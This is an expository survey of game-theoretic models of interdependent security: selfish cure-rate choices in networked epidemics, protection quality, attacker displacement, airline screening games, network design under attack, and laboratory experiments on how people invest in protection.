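Suppose every node starts with the number 1, and in each round every node's number becomes the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The average factor by which the numbers grow per round settles at $\lambda$. An outbreak spreads in a similar way early on, when nearly every neighbour is still healthy. The infection then multiplies at rate $\beta\lambda$ and recovery removes it at rate $\delta$, so it survives only if $\beta\lambda > \delta$.

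If every node has $d$ neighbours, $\lambda = d$. Adding a link never lowers $\lambda$, and a hub with $k$ neighbours makes it at least $\sqrt{k}$, however sparse the rest of the network is.

*Protecting Against Network Infections* (Omic, Orda and Van Mieghem, 2009) compares a line of nodes with a star. Both join $N$ nodes with $N-1$ links, but $\lambda$ is about 2 for the line and $\sqrt{N-1}$ for the star. With 100 nodes, $\beta = 1$ and the same cure rate at every node, a rate of about 2 ends the infection in the line, but ending it in the star takes a rate of 9.95.

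Equal cure rates are wasteful in the star. Omic and colleagues prove that the lowest total cure rate that ends the infection is twice the number of links, reached when each node's cure rate equals its number of neighbours. That total is 198 for both networks. In the star, the centre then cures at rate 99 and each outer node at rate 1. With equal rates, the star would need a total of 995.

### When each node buys its own cure rate

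In the game that Omic and colleagues build on this process, $\beta$ is 1 and each player chooses its cure rate to minimise

$$c_i\delta_i + v_i ,$$

the price of its protection plus the share of time it is infected. The loss from being infected all the time is therefore 1.

If protection costs everyone 1 or more per unit, the only equilibrium is for nobody to buy any, and the whole network stays infected. A player with $d$ neighbours always buys some if the price is below $1/d$, because even if all its neighbours are permanently infected, buying a small cure rate $\varepsilon$ keeps it healthy about $\varepsilon/d$ of the time.

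The price at which a player is certain to invest is therefore lowest for hubs, even though hubs should cure fastest. In the star of 100 nodes at a price of 0.1, clearing the infection would cost 19.8 in total, of which the centre would pay 9.9 to avoid a loss of 1. In equilibrium, the centre buys nothing and is always infected. Each outer player buys a cure rate of about 2.2 and is still infected 32% of the time, and the total cost is 53.7.

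Hota and Sundaram (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Choice of Curing Rates Against Networked SIS Epidemics by Human Decision-Makers*, find the same pattern more generally. When everyone faces the same price, if nodes with a given number of neighbours buy no protection, nodes with more neighbours also buy none. They use a coarser approximation that treats all nodes with the same number of neighbours as a single player, which removes free-riding within each group. They also report that Omic and colleagues' proof that an equilibrium always exists relies on an assumption about the shape of the infection curve, which later work found does not hold in general.

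Omic and colleagues show that no equilibrium has cure rates higher than needed to end the infection, because a player could then lower its cure rate, save money and stay healthy. Players can still stop exactly at the threshold, where infection is also zero, so Laszka and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that selfish players never extinguish the infection.

Two linked players who face the same price end the infection if that price is at most 0.5. In one equilibrium, each buys a cure rate of 1, but there are also unequal equilibria. At a price of 0.01, one player may buy a cure rate of 9.5 and the other about 0.105, at a total cost nearly five times the optimum. Omic and colleagues warn that the price of anarchy may be "prohibitively high" when players care a lot about security, but their evidence is an upper bound, which by their reasoning is 100 in this example.

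In a large network, selfish players end the infection only if protection is almost free. Suppose $N$ nodes have $d$ neighbours each and all cure at rate $d$. A player who cuts its rate by a small amount $\varepsilon$ saves $c\varepsilon$ and lets the infection return at a level of about $\varepsilon/(Nd)$, so it will make the cut if $c$ is above $1/(Nd)$. For 100 nodes with four neighbours each, this limit is 0.0025, but ending the infection is worthwhile for the group at any price below 0.25.

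### A simplified version

The game is much easier to solve if each player takes its neighbours' infection level as given and ignores its own effect on them. Suppose again that every node has $d$ neighbours and that all are infected a share $v$ of the time. A player with cure rate $\delta$ is then infected a share $dv/(dv+\delta)$ of the time, and its best choice satisfies

$$c = \frac{dv}{(dv+\delta)^2}.$$

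In equilibrium the player's own infection level must also be $v$, so $dv + \delta = d$. Substituting gives $v = cd$. With $d = 4$ and $c = 0.1$, the infection level is 40%. Each player pays 0.24 for a cure rate of 2.4, and each player's total cost is 0.64.

If all the players raise their cure rates together, infection falls linearly, $v = 1 - \delta/d$. Each extra unit of cure rate costs $c$ and saves $1/d$, so whenever $cd$ is below 1 the best joint choice is to eliminate the infection. In the example this takes a cure rate of 4 and costs each player 0.40. This outcome isn't an equilibrium in the example, because a player whose neighbors are uninfected stops paying for a cure.

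The table shows what happens at the same price as the number of neighbours rises.

| Neighbours | Infected in equilibrium | Cure rate bought | Cost per player: equilibrium, optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.36, 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.4 | 0.64, 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.4 | 0.84, 0.60 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.6 | 0.96, 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |

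As the number of neighbours rises, players first buy more protection and then stop buying it, because reinfection comes too quickly for a cure to be worth much. The price of anarchy is $2 - cd$, so it never exceeds 2. This bound assumes that all nodes are alike; in the star, at the same price, the price of anarchy is about 2.7. *Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion* (Zhang and Kapoor, 2025) uses a different model, in which population groups choose between policies, and obtains a price of anarchy of $e^{R_0}/R_0$, where $R_0$ is the contagion's reproduction number. This is 3.7 when $R_0$ is 2 and about 30 when it is 5.

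The simplification overstates the infection somewhat. A player that recovers faster infects its neighbours less, so they reinfect it less. If players allow for this, the 40% falls to about 35% in a large random network and to 29% in a group of five nodes all linked to each other.

Players' choices in this game can be substitutes or complements. With $d = 4$ and $c = 0.1$, a player chooses a cure rate of 1.6 if its neighbours are infected 10% of the time, 2.5 if they are infected 62.5% of the time, and 2.3 if they are always infected. Protection by others therefore encourages a player to invest more when infection is widespread, but less once infection is less common.

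Misjudging the odds can also change how much protection players buy. People tend to underweight probabilities close to 1, so a small chance of escaping a near-certain infection feels larger than it is. Hota and Sundaram prove that players who think this way always buy some protection, whatever the price. At $d = 4$ and $c = 0.3$, protection costs more than it saves, so players who judge probabilities correctly buy none. When players distort probabilities fairly strongly, the infection level falls from 100% to 91%, but the cost per player rises from 1 to 1.02.

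### Weak and strong protection on a random network

Some epidemic games make protection a yes-or-no choice. In *Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks* (2014), the cure rates are fixed and each player decides whether to buy antivirus software. Lelarge and Bolot's 2008 model, which Lelarge restated in 2012, also uses a yes-or-no choice. Its infection spreads only once, as in the inoculation game, but a protected node may still catch it.

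The players belong to a very large random network. An unprotected player is directly infected with probability $p$, and a protected player never is. Each infected player then infects an unprotected neighbour with probability $q^+$ and a protected neighbour with the lower probability $q$. Protection is strong if $q = 0$ and weak if $q > 0$.

In Lelarge's example, each node has ten neighbours on average, with $p = 0.01$, $q^+ = 0.5$ and, for weak protection, $q = 0.1$. His equations give the following values of protection to a player who loses 1 if infected.

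| Share of players protected | Value of strong protection | Value of weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 96% | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Strong protection, such as a perfect vaccine, loses value as more players buy it. Weak protection is worth little while nearly everyone is infected, because a protected player with ten infected neighbours will probably catch the infection from one of them. As more players buy weak protection, its value rises at first because the risk falls faster for protected players than for unprotected ones. Its value falls again once the infection is rare enough for unprotected players to be fairly safe.

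At a price of 0.45, weak protection has two stable equilibria. If nobody has it, it is worth 0.36, so nobody buys it and almost everyone is infected. If 96% have it, its value equals its price, and each player's total cost is 0.63, compared with 0.99 in the first equilibrium. To reach the second equilibrium, slightly more than half the players would have to buy protection before others wanted to follow. This coordination problem exists at prices from 0.36 to about 0.54. Below that range nearly everyone buys protection, and above it nobody does.

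(Laszka and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Lelarge found several equilibria under strong protection too, if players' losses differ. In the 2012 version this can't happen, since the price that the next buyer will pay then falls steadily as more players buy.)

Better protection at the same price can lower adoption. At a price of 0.3, 98% of players buy the weak version but only 77% would buy the strong one, because the strong one makes free-riding safer. Security can still improve when adoption falls. In this example, switching to strong protection cuts the share of infected players from about 10% to 7%, and the cost per player from 0.39 to 0.30.

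The problem is greater if a single company sells the protection. Laszka and colleagues cite Lelarge's finding that a monopolist has no incentive to offer high quality. With the numbers above, it could earn at most about 0.48 per player from either version, so it would gain nothing by paying to develop the better one. But to earn that much from the weak version, it would have to charge a price at which there is also an equilibrium where nobody buys.

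Lelarge also proves that, in his general model, too few players buy protection in equilibrium whether or not there is a coordination problem.

### Who is linked to whom

Richard La studies games on large networks in which some nodes have many more links than others. Attackers strike players directly, and victims can pass attacks on to their neighbours. Each player chooses how much to invest in security. To keep the model solvable, La groups players by their number of links and follows only the average behaviour of each group.

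*Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) examines what happens to a player whose own number of links stays the same while the network around it becomes more connected. The relevant measure is the average number of links a neighbour has, which can be much higher than the average across all nodes. If half the nodes have one link and half have nine, the average across all nodes is five. But nine-tenths of link ends are at nodes with nine links, so a neighbour has 8.2 links on average.

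La proves that a player suffers fewer attacks as its neighbours become better connected in this sense, both in equilibrium and at the social optimum. This is probably because well-connected players face more attacks and so invest more in security, which makes them safer neighbours. In the SIS game, by contrast, hubs are the first to give up protecting themselves.

The result doesn't mean that a more connected network is safer overall, since the players who gain links also gain more routes for attacks. In an earlier numerical study where players could buy protection, buy insurance or do nothing, La found that the probability of a large cascade rose with the number of links. He also derived an upper bound on the price of anarchy that grows in proportion to the average number of links.

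In *Effects of Degree Correlations in Interdependent Security*, La (2017) keeps the number of links at each node fixed and varies which nodes are linked to each other. In an assortative network, well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, as popular people do in social networks. In engineered networks such as the internet, hubs tend instead to link mostly to nodes with few links. La measures security by the average risk that a player faces from a neighbour, which is proportional to the expected number of attacks in the network.

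La finds that assortativity makes the network less secure if the available protection is ineffective and more secure if it is effective. The effect seems to depend on how safe the hubs are. Hubs face the most attacks, so with poor protection they remain the most dangerous neighbours even if they spend heavily. Linking them to each other then exposes the players with the most links to the greatest risk per link, which La proves is bad for the network as a whole. With good protection, heavy spending makes the hubs the safest neighbours, so linking them to each other lowers the risk per link for the players with the most links.

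Studies of networks without strategic players can't show this reversal. La cites simulations by the physicist Mark Newman in which assortativity made it easier for an infection to take hold but limited it to a smaller part of the network. Breaking up an assortative network by removing its best-connected nodes could also require removing about ten times as many. La's results suggest that a regulator needs to know both the shape of the network and how well protection works before deciding whether clusters of hubs are a danger. He presents these results as qualitative because his model leaves out the details of who infects whom.

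### Faster learning can raise infection

In the models so far, players know how widespread the infection is. In *Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* (Theodorakopoulos, Le Boudec and Baras, 2010), they find out only from time to time. The model adds a protected state, in which a user is immune but pays for security. Infected users become protected when they are disinfected. Healthy users decide whether to have protection when they learn the current infection level, and they want it only if that level is above some threshold.

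Infection persists in this model, and its level is higher when users learn faster. Suppose, for example, that infection spreads at rate 2 through a well-mixed population and that users recover at rate 1. Infection then holds steady only when half the users are susceptible and the other half are either infected or protected. As long as infection is too low to make protection seem worthwhile, protected users drop their protection as soon as they learn this. Users who learn more slowly therefore stay protected longer, and fewer users are infected. The infected share is 10% at a learning rate of 0.25, 25% at a rate of 1, and 40% at a rate of 4.

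Faster learning raises infection less when users want protection at lower levels of infection. In this example, if they want it whenever more than 20% are infected, infection can't settle above 20%, however fast they learn. Theodorakopoulos and his colleagues also split users into a "responsible" class, who protect themselves at low infection levels, and a "selfish" class, who wait until infection is higher and so partly free-ride on the others. Faster learning still raised infection, as it did in simulations that used records of people's real movements to determine who met whom.

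## Attackers who respond to defences

The worms in the inoculation and epidemic games infect whatever they can reach. An attacker who chooses targets may respond to one player's protection by attacking another, as a burglar may when a house has a visible alarm.

Suppose an attacker strikes one of ten firms each year, and the victim loses 1,000. A firm can buy complete protection for $c$. The attacker sees which firms are protected, picks an unprotected one at random, and gives up only if all ten are protected. Failures don't spread from firm to firm.

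Suppose an attacker will strike one of ten firms and cause a loss of 1,000. If no firm has protection and each is equally likely to be attacked, each has an expected loss of 100. A firm that buys protection saves itself 100, but the attacker then strikes one of the other nine, so the group still loses 1,000 unless all ten firms buy protection.

At $c = 150$ there are two equilibria. In one, nobody buys protection, because it would save a firm only 100. In the other, everybody does, because a firm that dropped its protection would be the only target and lose 1,000. The second equilibrium costs the firms 1,500 in total, more than they would have lost to the attack. It persists until $c$ reaches 1,000, where the price of anarchy is ten.

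Firms' choices are complements here even though protection is complete, so tipping is possible. Once four firms have bought protection, each of the other six faces an expected loss of 167, so they all buy it too. A regulator who subsidised those four would therefore tip the group into the worse equilibrium, in which all ten firms buy protection.

If the attacker couldn't see which firms were protected, it would choose its target at random. Each purchase of protection would then cut the group's losses by 100, so at $c = 150$ the firms would be right to buy none.

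Laszka and colleagues found few models of displacement, and attributed this to the difficulty of knowing whom an attacker will turn to next. They say that negative externalities affect investment much less than positive ones do, but also that displacement is hard to observe, so its effect may just be harder to detect.

### The weakest target

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studies an extreme form of displacement. In its weakest-target game, an attack occurs with probability $p$, always compromises the least protected player, and leaves the others unharmed. The game describes an attacker who can use any machine, perhaps to send spam, and takes the easiest one.

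The game has no equilibrium in which every player chooses a fixed level of protection. If several players tie for the lowest protection, each can avoid the attack by spending slightly more. If only one player has the lowest protection, the others can save money by cutting theirs to just above that level, and the weakest player can then overtake them at little extra cost. Spending rises until it equals the expected loss $pL$. At that point the weakest player does better to spend nothing, the others cut back too, and spending starts to rise again.

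In the equilibrium with random choices, a player spends more than $y$ on protection with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{y}{pL}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

This assumes that full protection costs at least $pL$. If $pL = 100$, players spend an average of 50 each when there are two of them and 90 each when there are ten. A player who spends $y$ is the weakest with probability $1 - y/100$, so its expected loss is $100 - y$. Its expected total cost is therefore 100 whatever it spends, the same as if it spent nothing and were certain to be the victim. Ten players together bear an expected cost of 1,000, including 900 spent on protection that only changes who the victim is.

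A planner would leave one player unprotected and have the other nine spend almost nothing, for a total cost of 100. Grossklags and his co-authors also let players insure themselves, for example by keeping backups, which reduces the loss from an attack but not its probability. If full self-insurance costs 50, the planner insures the unprotected player and the total falls to 50. In equilibrium each player then bears a cost of 50, so ten players together still pay ten times the optimum. The probability that a player relies on self-insurance alone is 50% with two players but 7% with ten, because in a larger group somebody else is more likely to be the weakest.

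In a second version, protection also makes an attack on the weakest player less likely to succeed. If full protection costs each player 40 and self-insurance costs 50, full protection for everyone is an equilibrium. The attacker achieves nothing, but ten players pay a total of 400, eight times the cost of insuring a single victim. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that players invest more in equilibrium than at the optimum for almost all parameter values.

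One proposal is to use a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers, in place of a real victim. This works only if the attacker is satisfied with the decoy. An attacker who recognised it and moved on would find nine players with almost no protection.

### Attackers who divide their effort

Most attackers are probably less single-minded. Hausken (2006), in *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment*, models security as a contest in which both sides spend. A firm with assets worth $W$ that invests $x$ against an attack of size $X$ keeps the share

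$$\frac{x}{x+X}.$$

Its payoff is this share of $W$ minus the cost $cx$, and its best investment is $\sqrt{XW/c} - X$. Suppose $W = 100$ and $c = 1$.

| Size of attack | Firm's investment | Share of assets kept | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Investment is highest when the attack is a quarter of the level at which the firm gives up. A growing threat therefore makes firms spend more at first and then less, as rising infection does in the epidemic game. Hausken states the same 25% rule in terms of the firm's required rate of return.

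Displacement can be weak in this model. Suppose an attacker with 50 to spend splits it equally between two firms that each invest 25 in defence. If one firm doubles its investment to 50, the attack on the other rises only from 25 to about 27, and the share of its assets that the other firm keeps falls from 50% to 48%. The better-defended firm is still worth attacking because the attacker can still take some of its assets. How much one firm's protection harms another therefore depends heavily on how sharply attackers respond to small differences in defence.

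Hausken finds that attackers concentrate on firms with large assets and on firms that get little security for their money. He distinguishes this substitution effect from an income effect, in which the attacker loses some money, tools or skills. Measures that cause such losses reduce the total attack without diverting it to other firms.

### An attacker in the airline game

In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz add an attacker to Kunreuther and Heal's game. The attacker chooses one airline to strike, or none, and gains whatever the airlines lose, minus the cost of attacking. Screening stops an attack through the airline's own desks. In the version they solve exactly, it does not stop an attack that arrives in a transferred bag. They assume that an airline would screen if it knew it was the target, and that the attacker would have a net gain from striking an airline known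 to be unprotected.

Under these assumptions, any equilibrium must involve random choices. If the attacker were certain to strike one airline, that airline would screen and the attack would fail. If the attacker were certain not to attack, no airline would screen, which would make an attack worthwhile.

Suppose one large airline and two small ones each lose 1,000 if a bomb explodes on one of their aircraft. If an unprotected airline accepts a bomb, it explodes on that airline's aircraft with probability 0.5. A bomb accepted by the large airline explodes on each small airline's aircraft with probability 0.2, and a bomb accepted by a small airline explodes on each of the other two airlines' aircraft with probability 0.05. An attack on an unprotected airline therefore causes expected damage of 900 if the airline is large and 600 if it is small. Each attack costs the attacker 60.

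If screening costs 100, an airline is indifferent between screening and not screening when it faces a 20% chance of attack, since $0.2 \times 500 = 100$. The attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away when an attack's expected damage is 60, which happens when the large airline screens 93% of the time and the small ones 90%. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes each airline with probability 20% and stays away 40% of the time.

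In general, if attacking player $i$ costs $A_i$ and does expected damage $H_i$ when $i$ is unprotected, the probabilities of attack and of investment for a player who sometimes invests are

$$y_i = \frac{c_i}{p_iL_i}, \qquad x_i = 1-\frac{A_i+v}{H_i},$$

where $v$ is the attacker's expected profit. Here $v$ is zero. If screening cost 200, each airline would need a 40% chance of attack before it would screen, and these chances can't add up to 120%. The attacker then always attacks. The large airline screens a third of the time, which makes it no more attractive than the small ones, and they don't screen at all.

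When the attacker responds to defences, the airline that endangers others most also screens most. It ignores the other airlines' losses, but the prospect of causing those losses draws the attacker to it. By contrast, in Kearns and Ortiz's simulations with a fixed threat, the busiest carriers chose not to invest in screening.

When screening costs 100, selfishness also raises the airlines' total cost only slightly. Their total cost in equilibrium is 309, including 36 in expected losses. If they could jointly commit to screening slightly more often, the attacker would stay away and the total would fall to about 273. They can't sustain this individually, because an airline that expects no attack has no reason to screen.

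If there is at most one attack, a bomb can't arrive both through an airline's own desks and in a transferred bag. That possibility was the only link between the two airlines' decisions in the basic game, and without it the airlines influence each other only through the attacker. An algorithm can then find every equilibrium in little more time than it takes to sort the players by $H_i - A_i$. Kearns and Ortiz had shown that a closely related problem with fixed threats is NP-complete.

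The problem becomes hard again in the general version, where protection may also block transferred attacks. *Interdependent defense games with applications to internet security* (2018) shows that there is probably no efficient way to decide whether a given attacker's strategy can be part of an equilibrium. But it gives an efficient method for finding an approximate equilibrium when the network is a tree with a single source.

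For larger networks, Chan and his co-authors let players gradually shift towards whatever costs them less. They tested this on a 2010 map of the internet with 27,106 networks, each run by an operator such as an internet provider, and 100,402 links. In this test, protection blocked nearly all transferred attacks.

In the paper's main example, the process found equilibria in which nobody invested. Protection cost a thousandth of the loss, so a typical player would buy it only if the chance of being attacked was at least 0.11%. An attacker with one attack could therefore spread the probability of that attack over 900 or more targets without giving any of them a reason to invest, and about 1,000 nodes did face a relatively high probability of attack.

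Those nodes were mostly at the edge of the network, with few or no outgoing links. But under the chosen parameters, an attack on any node of an unprotected network does the same expected damage, so in equilibrium the attacker has no reason to prefer the edge. The preference for edge nodes probably comes from the learning process.

Chan and his co-authors say their method solves such games "in a few seconds", but their fitted formula and timings imply two to four minutes for a game with randomly drawn parameters and a tolerance of 0.005. The formula gives about 130 rounds for that game, and each round took one or two seconds.

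### Random and targeted attacks compared

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar model an attacker who chooses a target and failures that spread randomly through a network. According to *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), each player in their model chooses any level of security for one node, and the attacker sees all the defences before choosing. A small game with these features shows when players invest too little or too much.

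Suppose each of ten players chooses the probability $x$ that its protection stops an attack on its own node, at a cost of $x^2/2$. An attack that gets through spreads from the victim to each of the other nine players with probability 0.2. The victim and each player the attack reaches lose 1, so the expected total damage is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$.

If the attack strikes at random, a player's protection matters to that player only when the attack starts at its own node, which happens one time in ten, so it chooses $x = 0.1$. The best joint choice, which takes into account the damage to everyone, is 0.28. *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019) reaches a similar result in its own game with random attacks, where equilibrium investment is below the optimum, falls towards zero as the network grows, and doesn't depend on the network's shape.

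If the attacker strikes the least-protected node, any protection level that all players share below the maximum of 1 is unstable, because a player who protects slightly more diverts the attack to another node. The only equilibrium in which no player chooses randomly is full protection for everyone.

| | Protection chosen | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody protects | 0 | 2.80 |
| Equilibrium, random attack | 0.10 | 2.57 |
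| Optimum, either attack | 0.28 | 2.41 |
| Equilibrium, targeted attack | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Players facing a targeted attack therefore spend nearly twice what the attack would have cost them if they had done nothing.

If failures spread more easily, so that a successful attack reaches each other player with probability 0.9, the optimal level of protection rises to 0.91. Full protection against a targeted attack is then only slightly too much, while the 0.1 that players choose against a random attack is far too little. Diverting an attack to a neighbour helps a player less if the attack will probably spread back through the network. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2017), in the journal version of *Multidefender Security Games*, likewise find that the network's structure and the probability of spread determine whether defenders over-invest or under-invest.

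Lou and colleagues model defenders who each protect several targets, as a company with many sites does. Even one defender's best response is then hard to compute, and they use a mixed-integer linear program, a standard method for optimising over yes-or-no choices.

Ownership matters too, because an owner gains nothing by diverting an attack from one of its sites to another. If two companies own five sites each in the example with ten firms, a company that drops all its protection saves $5c$ and loses 1,000. The wasteful equilibrium therefore disappears once $c$ exceeds 200, whereas with ten separate owners it lasts until $c$ exceeds 1,000.

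### Choosing the network as well as the protection

In the games described so far, the links between nodes are fixed in advance. Goyal and Vigier (2014) and Dziubiński and Goyal study how to design and defend a network against an attacker. The designer must weigh the benefits of connecting nodes against the routes those links give an attacker. Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal examine what changes when each node chooses its own protection.

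In an example with 12 nodes, each node's value to its owner equals the number of nodes it can reach, including itself, so a connected group of $m$ nodes is worth $m^2$ in total. The attacker destroys one unprotected node and every node it can reach from there through other unprotected ones. It chooses the starting node that lets it do the most damage.

| Design | Value that survives |
|---|---|
| One connected group, no protection | 0 |
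| Two groups of six, no protection | 36 |
| Three groups of four, no protection | 32 |
| Twelve separate nodes, no protection | 11 |
| Star with a protected centre | 121 |

Without protection, the best design splits the network into two separate groups of equal size. If the designer can protect one node for less than 85, a star with a protected centre is better, because the attacker can destroy only one outer node. If the centre's protection fails, an attack on an outer node destroys the whole star. Even so, before subtracting the price of protection, the star does better on average than the two groups until the failure rate reaches about 70%.

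The best network design can change when each node's owner decides whether to buy protection. Suppose that protection costs 20. A star with a protected centre is worth 101 after that cost, but the player at the centre would gain only 11 from the protection and so won't buy it. The attacker would then destroy the whole star, so a designer who foresees this splits the network in half, which preserves a value of 36.

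At a price of 5, the player at the centre buys protection, and the result can be worth 116. But in another equilibrium, all 12 players buy it because anyone who didn't would be the only target, and the result is worth 84. The same star can therefore have too little or too much protection, depending on the price.

Deciding which nodes to protect is easier with a single owner. Letchford and Vorobeychik, in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, study a defender who commits to a randomised policy that the attacker can observe. For each possible target, their method finds the best policy under which the attacker would choose that target, then picks the best of these. They keep the problem manageable by assuming, as in the airline game, that protection matters only at the node where an attack starts.

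A defender who ignores the links between nodes can do worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of nodes. Suppose 99 outer nodes depend on a centre, each node is worth 1, and protecting a node costs 2. A defender who considers each node separately protects nothing and loses 100 when the attacker strikes the centre. Protecting the centre would have limited the total cost to 3.

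### Attackers who exploit a learning defender

Random policies work because the attacker can't tell what the defender will do on a given day. A defender who learns from experience may be easier to exploit. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender that uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The attacker knows the algorithm and sees every move, so it can calculate the defender's estimates and the probability of each possible next move. It can also choose attacks partly to influence what the defender learns.

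The game builds on Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar's *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (2009). Each node's value includes part of the value of the nodes that depend on it, and compromising one node makes others easier to attack. Nguyen and colleagues note that an attacker may choose an easier target over a valuable node that is hard to compromise.

In the three-node network that Arslantas and colleagues test, defending the most valuable node doesn't initially divert an attacker who looks only one step ahead. Attacking that node brings an expected immediate gain of 5.1 even if the defender is guarding it, compared with 4.4 for attacking the next best node unguarded.

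In one reported game, an omniscient attacker can significantly outperform a naive defender. This is close to a worst case, since few real attackers know a defender's algorithm and see every move. The game has only one defender, so it shows how an attacker can exploit predictable behaviour but not how several defenders affect each other's incentives.

### What carries over from fixed-threat models

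A player who stops a failure from spreading benefits others even when the attacker chooses the target. Under-investment therefore remains likely if failures spread easily, or if attackers can't see who is protected. The method for finding tipping sets also still works whenever players' choices are complements, but a planner first has to check that the equilibrium reached by tipping is better than the current one.

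Once attackers respond to defences, more protection by one player can harm the rest, and players can buy too much of it. There may also be no stable set of choices, in which case a model can predict only how often players protect themselves.

Even a small share of targeted attacks can sustain the wasteful equilibrium in which every firm buys protection. Letchford and Vorobeychik point out that accidental failures are far more common than attacks, and their model includes both. In the example with ten firms, where protection costs 150, suppose that some attacks are targeted and the rest strike at random. If nine firms have protection, the tenth will also want it as long as at least 5.6% of attacks are targeted. The equilibrium can therefore persist when nearly 95% of attacks are random, although at that level, if one firm dropped its protection, all the others would drop theirs.

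## What experiments and incident data show

Most of the models so far assume that players care only about their own costs and judge every risk correctly. Economists have tested these assumptions in the laboratory by paying students to play small versions of the games. The researchers set the costs and risks, so they know what a selfish player should do. Data on real incidents are less precise, but they give some idea of how much a failure at one firm harms others.

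### Sure and uncertain losses

Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, recruited 520 people, mostly undergraduates, to play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After every ten rounds, players were randomly paired again. Protection cost 12 units of play money.

In one version, protection cost 12 and losses were certain. If one player went without protection, both lost 10, and if both did, each lost 16. A player whose partner had protection therefore saved 2 by going without, but when both went without, each lost 4 more than if both had paid for protection. In another version, each unprotected player had a 40% chance of causing both to lose 25. The average losses were still 10 and 16, so players who cared only about averages should have treated the two versions alike.

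In theory, if both players are selfish and know it, neither buys protection, whether losses are certain or uncertain. Neither has a reason to protect in the tenth and last round, so protecting in the ninth can't encourage the other to protect in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In the experiment, players bought protection 57% of the time when losses were certain. When losses were uncertain, they bought it 31% of the time if they could see their partner's choice and 35% if they saw only whether they had suffered a loss. The prediction of no investment was wrong in every case, but players came much closer to it when losses were uncertain, as they are in the model.

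Luck explains part of the difference. A player who had gone without protection while the partner paid for it was less likely to reciprocate if no loss followed. With a 40% risk, no loss occurs in six rounds out of ten. The gap also widened with experience. *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the study, reports that as players moved from one partner to the next, protection became more common when losses were certain but slightly less common when they were uncertain.

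Seeing the partner's choice made little difference to how often players bought protection overall. But players who were told that their partner had bought protection were more likely to buy it in the next round than players who could only deduce this from the outcome.

The researchers also varied the probability of a loss, adjusting its size to keep the averages roughly equal. Players bought protection 26% of the time at a probability of 0.2, 31% at 0.4 and 41% at 0.6. Only the second increase was statistically clear, and the payoffs may partly explain it. At 0.6 the loss was 19, so going without protection next to a protected partner saved only 0.6 on average instead of 2. Serious breaches are also much less likely than the losses in this experiment, so the pattern may not extend to them.

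Firms usually make security decisions in groups, which may behave differently from individuals. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther had 202 people play either alone against another individual or in a group of three against another group. The uncertain version was the basic airline game with $p = 0.4$, $q = 0.2$, $L = 100$ and $c = 45$. The cost of protection, $c$, was within the range of 40 to 52 that makes this game a prisoner's dilemma. In the sure version, players paid the average losses. The table gives the share of decisions to buy protection.

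| | Losses certain | Losses uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 78% | 22% |
| Groups of three | 32% | 52% |

Psychologists have often found that groups cooperate less than individuals, but here uncertainty reversed the result. Gong and colleagues suggest that when losses are certain, one member notices that going without protection is always to the group's advantage and persuades the others. When losses are uncertain, that argument is harder to make, and members may worry about being blamed for a loss. They did not test this explanation, but two later studies in *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?* found that guilt and fear of blame made group members more concerned about risk.

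This is a reason for care in applying results from individuals to firms. But the sure version had only 16 groups and the uncertain one 30, and three students sharing a small prize are not much like a company with a security budget.

### Coordination and tipping

Tipping can't occur in a prisoner's dilemma, so testing for it requires a game with two equilibria. In *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) tested such a game and found that players often failed to coordinate on protection when they all chose at once. They did better when they could choose when to move, so that some could invest first and others could respond. They also invested together more often when their own protection could prevent the largest single threat they faced.

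*Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010) studied a similar game with 95 students. In the basic version, seven players each received 30 cents a round and could lose 24 cents. Protection cost 4 cents. If no other player had protection, the chance of a loss was 40% without it and 38% with it. Each other player who bought protection lowered an unprotected player's chance by 2 percentage points and a protected player's by 5. Protection was therefore worth buying only if at least five of the other six players bought it.

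Everyone buying protection and nobody buying it were both equilibria, but groups reached one or the other in only about 3% of rounds. Given the group sizes, players choosing at random with equal odds would have done as well. When Shafran made both choices free and adjusted the probabilities to keep the average payoffs the same, the rate rose to 10%. It fell to 4% when players returned to the original game, so the improvement did not come from practice alone.

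Players reacted more to their own luck than to what the others did. Among unprotected players, those who suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy protection in the next round than those who didn't. But players were no more likely to buy protection after a round in which buying it would have been the best response to the others' choices. This is a problem for the theory of tipping, which assumes that people notice when others have invested and follow them.

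The incentives to follow others were weak, though. At the standard stakes without a subsidy, a player gained on average less than a tenth of a cent a round from protection if five others had it, and 0.8 cents if all six did. Players saw the probabilities but not the average payoffs, so they could easily have missed such small differences.

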